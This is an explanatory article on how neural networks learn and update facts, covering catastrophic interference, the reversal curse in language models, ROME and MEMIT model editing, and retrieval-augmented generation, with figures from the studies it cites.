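In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a network with 50 hidden units to add. They trained it on the 17 sums that contain a 1, such as 1 + 4 and 9 + 1, until it got them all right, and then only on sums that contain a 2. After one pass through the new sums, it got 57 per cent of the old ones right, and after two passes 30 per cent (Hetherington and Seidenberg, 1989, *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?*). Accuracy fell to 1 per cent within ten passes and to zero by the fifteenth (French, 1999, *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*). McCloskey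 and Cohen called this catastrophic interference. People also forget old material when they learn something similar, but much more gradually.

This happens because similar sums share most of their input units. Each digit switches on three neighbouring units, so 1 and 2 have two units in common. The sums 1 + 4 and 2 + 4 each switch on seven units, counting the plus sign, and six of these are the same. Any correction that brings the network's answer for 2 + 4 closer to 6 therefore also changes its answer for 1 + 4. If both sums are in the training data, the next example of 1 + 4 corrects the damage, and the weights settle on values that work for both sums. McCloskey and Cohen had removed the old sums from the training data, so no later example corrected the answer for 1 + 4.

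The network had kept some of its old knowledge. Hetherington and Seidenberg repeated the experiment and found the same collapse, but then trained the network on the old sums again. Its accuracy on them rose from 12.5 to 86.3 per cent in three passes, and it relearned them faster than it learned a new set of sums containing a 3. They also argued that the original schedule was unrealistic, because children keep practising old sums while they learn new ones. When they phased each set in and out, the network still got 91 per cent of the first set right 35 passes after it had last trained on it.

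The obvious remedy is still rehearsal, which means mixing old examples with new ones, but it requires keeping the old examples. In 1995 Anthony Robins found a partial substitute. He fed random inputs to a trained network, recorded its outputs, and mixed these artificial examples with the new ones. The artificial examples roughly describe what the network already does, so training on them helps to preserve that behavior. French notes that real examples work better.

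Another approach is to make the network's internal patterns overlap less, so that new learning disturbs fewer old facts, but networks with sparser patterns tend to generalise less well to new examples. French also reports that in a very regular domain, the interference can vanish if the network first trains on a random sample of examples. This may partly explain why companies can fine-tune language models without wiping out most of what the models have learned. Such initial training helps less when the new fact contradicts an old one, because the new example does not fit the pattern the network has learned.

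### A fact learned in one direction

The family-tree program could reverse "Anna is a parent of Ben" as soon as it had the fact. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested whether language models can do the same. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3, a 175-billion-weight model from 2020, on facts about invented celebrities. For 30 of the facts, the name always came first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". For another 30, the description came first. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings. The table shows how often the model then gave exactly the right answer to new questions.

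| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50 per cent figure is partly due to the scoring, since a description is harder to reproduce exactly than a name. In the reverse direction, the model gave the right name no higher probability than a random name, so it had not learned even a weak link. Adding far more training sentences did not help, nor did including other celebrities whose facts appeared in both orders.

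This follows from next-token training. When a training sentence puts Daphne Barrington's name before the film, the model learns to predict the film from her name. It never has to predict her name from the film, so training doesn't strengthen the link in that direction.

Berglund and colleagues found a similar gap for real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time, but could name the celebrity when given the parent only 33 per cent of the time. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name Tom Cruise as her son. This is weaker evidence than the first experiment, because the researchers did not know how often each order occurred in GPT-4's training text. The model may also have learned to avoid questions about private individuals.

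Other ways of training reduce the problem. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, a model trained to fill in gaps in a text, reached about 80 per cent accuracy on a reversal task, while Llama scored zero. Modified fine-tuning raised Llama's score by about 70 points. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on each text twice, once forwards and once with the word order reversed but the names intact. These models did far better on reversals than ordinary models trained with the same amount of computation. The reversal curse is therefore an inductive bias of left-to-right training, not a limit on what a network can store. Golovneva and colleagues doubt that more ordinary text would remove it, because most facts are rarely mentioned.

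### The same facts in the prompt

A model that cannot reverse a fact from its fine-tuning data can often do so when the fact is in its prompt. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods by giving Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024, the same information either by fine-tuning or in the prompt.

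On the invented celebrities, the model had to choose between four names. After fine-tuning, it scored close to zero, below the 25 per cent it would get by guessing, because it always chose names it had been trained to produce. With the data in its prompt, its score was nearly perfect.

Other tests used invented words, so the model could not rely on what it already knew. Given "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon", for instance, it had to conclude that all troff are yomp. Fine-tuning did better than chance on these problems, but putting the statements in the prompt worked much better. The prompt's advantage was smaller when the model only had to reverse a comparison, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon".

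The largest test disguised 110 real categories of animals and objects, so that dogs became "gruds" and mammals "abmes". Fine-tuning alone had some success with reversals, and Lampinen and colleagues think other facts may have helped. For example, a model that has learned that eagles have wings has a second reason to connect eagles with birds. But when the only fact given about a category was which larger category it belonged to, the model struggled to infer its other properties, and putting the data in the prompt hardly helped. A rule-based program would make this inference in one step, so a model that reads a fact in its prompt still reasons less reliably than a logic program.

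The researchers also improved fine-tuning by having a language model read the training data and write rephrasings, reversals and further conclusions, which they added to the fine-tuning examples. In many tests, the model did better after this fine-tuning than with the original data in its prompt. A network can therefore store the consequences of a fact, but something has to work them out beforehand and add them to the training examples. The study covered only one model, and its invented words may have made the tasks harder than real ones.

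### Changing the weights by calculation

Fine-tuning relies on many small corrections. A more targeted approach is to find the weights that hold a fact and calculate the change that would replace that fact. The best-known method is Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They developed it mainly to test a theory of where language models store facts.

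Besides attention, each layer of a transformer has a feed-forward part, whose hidden units process each position separately. To find out which parts recall a fact, Meng and colleagues ran the model three times, a procedure they call causal tracing:

1. They ran it normally on "The Space Needle is in downtown" and recorded its activations. The model predicted "Seattle".
2. They added random noise to the tokens for "Space Needle", which made "Seattle" less likely.
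3. They kept the noise but restored one of the recorded activations, and measured how much of the lost probability returned.

Meng and colleagues did this for 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. On average, the noise reduced the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single activation in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. At that token, the feed-forward parts contributed up to 6.6 points and attention only 1.6. They concluded that feed-forward parts in the middle layers recall facts about a subject after the model has processed the subject's name.

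They then treated one feed-forward part as a memory. The activity of its hidden units when the model reads a name is the key, k, and multiplying it by a table of weights, W, gives the value, v = Wk, which carries the stored facts. To move the Space Needle to Paris, the method averages the key for "Space Needle" over several contexts to get k\*, and searches for a value v\* that makes the model answer "Paris". The new weights are

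Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*).

C summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text. Meng and colleagues estimated C from Wikipedia. The change is "rank-one" because all its rows are multiples of the same list of numbers.

A small example shows what C is for. Suppose each key has two numbers and each value has one, with 1 meaning Seattle and −1 meaning Paris. The Space Needle has the key (1, 0), and Pike Place Market, also in Seattle, has the key (0.6, 0.8). With weights of (1, 0.5), both have a value of 1. The simplest edit changes the first weight to −1. This moves the Space Needle to Paris, but it also changes the market's value to −0.6 + 0.4 = −0.2, which is closer to Paris than to Seattle. If C is computed from these two keys, the formula instead gives weights of (−1, 2). The Space Needle's value is then −1, and the market's is still −0.6 + 1.6 = 1.

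If a third landmark has the key (0.8, 0.6), the edit reduces its value from 1.1 to 0.4. With only two weights, no edit could change the Space Needle's value and leave both of the other values exactly the same. A real feed-forward part has thousands of hidden units, so there is much more room to change one fact without affecting others, but it also stores many more facts that an edit should leave unchanged.

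Meng and colleagues tested ROME on false statements, such as the claim that the physicist Pierre Curie worked in medicine. The table gives their results for 7,500 edits to GPT-2 XL, each made separately. It shows how often the model preferred the new answer to the old one for the edited statement and its paraphrases, and how often the model still preferred the correct answer for similar subjects.

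| Method | Edited statement | Paraphrases | Similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on each change | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

Ordinary fine-tuning spread the new answer to other subjects, and limiting the fine-tuning made the model fail to give the new answer when the prompt was reworded. ROME avoided both problems, but Meng and colleagues acknowledge that its edits work in only one direction. Changing what the model says about the Space Needle does not change its answer when asked for Seattle's best-known landmark. Changing that answer takes a separate edit.

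### Do the consequences change too?

Paraphrased questions test only the edited fact, not whether the model has updated other facts that depend on it. In 2023 Roi Cohen and colleagues published RippleEdits, a set of 5,000 edits with questions about their consequences. After an edit that makes Jack Depp the son of Johnny Depp, for example, the model should also identify him as Lily-Rose Depp's brother. The editing methods they tested often failed to make such changes. Simply stating the new fact in the prompt gave the best results.

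Zexuan Zhong and colleagues found the same weakness that year with questions that combine several facts. After an edit that changed the British prime minister, a model could name the new one but often answered wrongly when asked who the prime minister was married to. These results fit how ROME works. It changes what one feed-forward part produces when the model reads a particular name, and it has no step for finding other facts that depend on the new one.

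Later work also cast doubt on whether locating a fact in a network helps in editing it. Meng and colleagues had found that edits generalised best at around layer 18, close to where causal tracing gave its strongest results. In 2023, Peter Hase and colleagues found that the tracing result for an individual fact gave almost no indication of which layer was best to edit. The choice of layer predicted whether an edit would succeed much better than the tracing result did.

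One likely reason is that every layer adds its output to a running total, which later layers take as input. An edit can add a strong push towards "Paris" at a layer that plays little part in recalling "Seattle". Causal tracing may still be right about where the model normally recalls the fact, but a successful edit is weaker evidence for that location than it first seemed, because an edit elsewhere might have worked as well. Researchers have continued to use tracing as a guide. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) traced facts in a two-layer toy model, found that the first layer had more influence, and edited that layer.

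### Many edits, and harder tests

ROME changes one fact at a time, and keeping a model up to date would take thousands of changes. Its successor, MEMIT, spreads edits over several layers and can make up to 10,000 at once, according to the 2023 paper *Editing Common Sense in Transformers*. Making edits one after another is harder, because each edit starts from weights that earlier ones have altered. In 2024 Akshat Gupta and colleagues found that models edited this way first forgot earlier edits gradually, then broke down abruptly and lost other abilities as well. McCloskey and Cohen had found much the same problem when they trained a network on sums.

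In *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025), Wanli Yang and colleagues tested editing methods under more realistic conditions. Earlier tests had fed the model the correct answer token by token as it responded, and stopped it at the right length. Without this help, the methods succeeded on only 38.5 per cent of single edits, compared with about 96 per cent in earlier reports, and they failed badly after 1,000 successive edits. But in the same year, Xiaojie Gu and colleagues reported that a model could still recall its edits accurately after a million of them were made with their method, UltraEdit. If that holds up, the number of edits may no longer be the main obstacle. Recalling an edit is easier than applying its consequences, though, and Yang's results show how much a score can depend on how researchers collect the answers.

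### Keeping facts outside the weights

Often the practical solution is to leave the weights unchanged. A company that wants a model to know its current prices can put them in the prompt. If there are too many documents to include, a search program can find the passages relevant to each question and add only those. This is called retrieval-augmented generation. A model can also use tools, for example to query a database. The family tree could then stay in a program with written rules, as in hybrid systems that combine a network with symbolic software.

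Patrick Lewis and colleagues showed the advantage of this in 2020, when they introduced retrieval-augmented generation. They asked a model about world leaders whose posts changed hands between 2016 and 2018, and gave it a copy of Wikipedia from one of those years to search. It got 70 per cent of the 2016 leaders right with the 2016 copy and 68 per cent of the 2018 leaders with the 2018 copy, but 12 per cent or less when the years did not match. Replacing the documents updated the model's answers without further training, and anyone could check or correct the text it used.

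Retrieval avoids catastrophic interference, because adding a document does not change any weights. It also helps with reversals, which models handle much better when the fact is in the prompt. But it cannot help if the search misses the right passage. A question about the prime minister's spouse may need two searches, since the page about the spouse might not mention the office. The old fact is also still in the weights, and the model may rely on it instead of the new document. Longer prompts are also harder for the model, which is partly why Lampinen and colleagues had to leave out seven eighths of the documents in their largest datasets.

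Some changes must be made in the weights. Text in the prompt cannot reliably make a model forget how to produce a dangerous substance, because a user may find a way around it. For this kind of reason, Barez and colleagues still include knowledge editing among the possible safety uses of interpretability. A new skill can also be hard to teach in a prompt if it takes thousands of examples.

It is unclear how far the newest models share these weaknesses. The reversal and ROME experiments used models released between 2019 and 2024, and Lampinen and colleagues left it to later research to test newer models that reason before they answer. Such a model might find Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son by listing famous actors and recalling each one's mother, which would give the right answer without any link from her name to his. Her name is also no longer a good test, because so many articles about the reversal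 curse now mention her son. A fair test would need new facts that appear in the training data in only one order, and the model would have to answer without searching documents or reasoning first. If the model failed that test but succeeded when it could search and reason, its users might never notice the gap, but the gap would still matter to anyone trying to correct the model by changing its weights.
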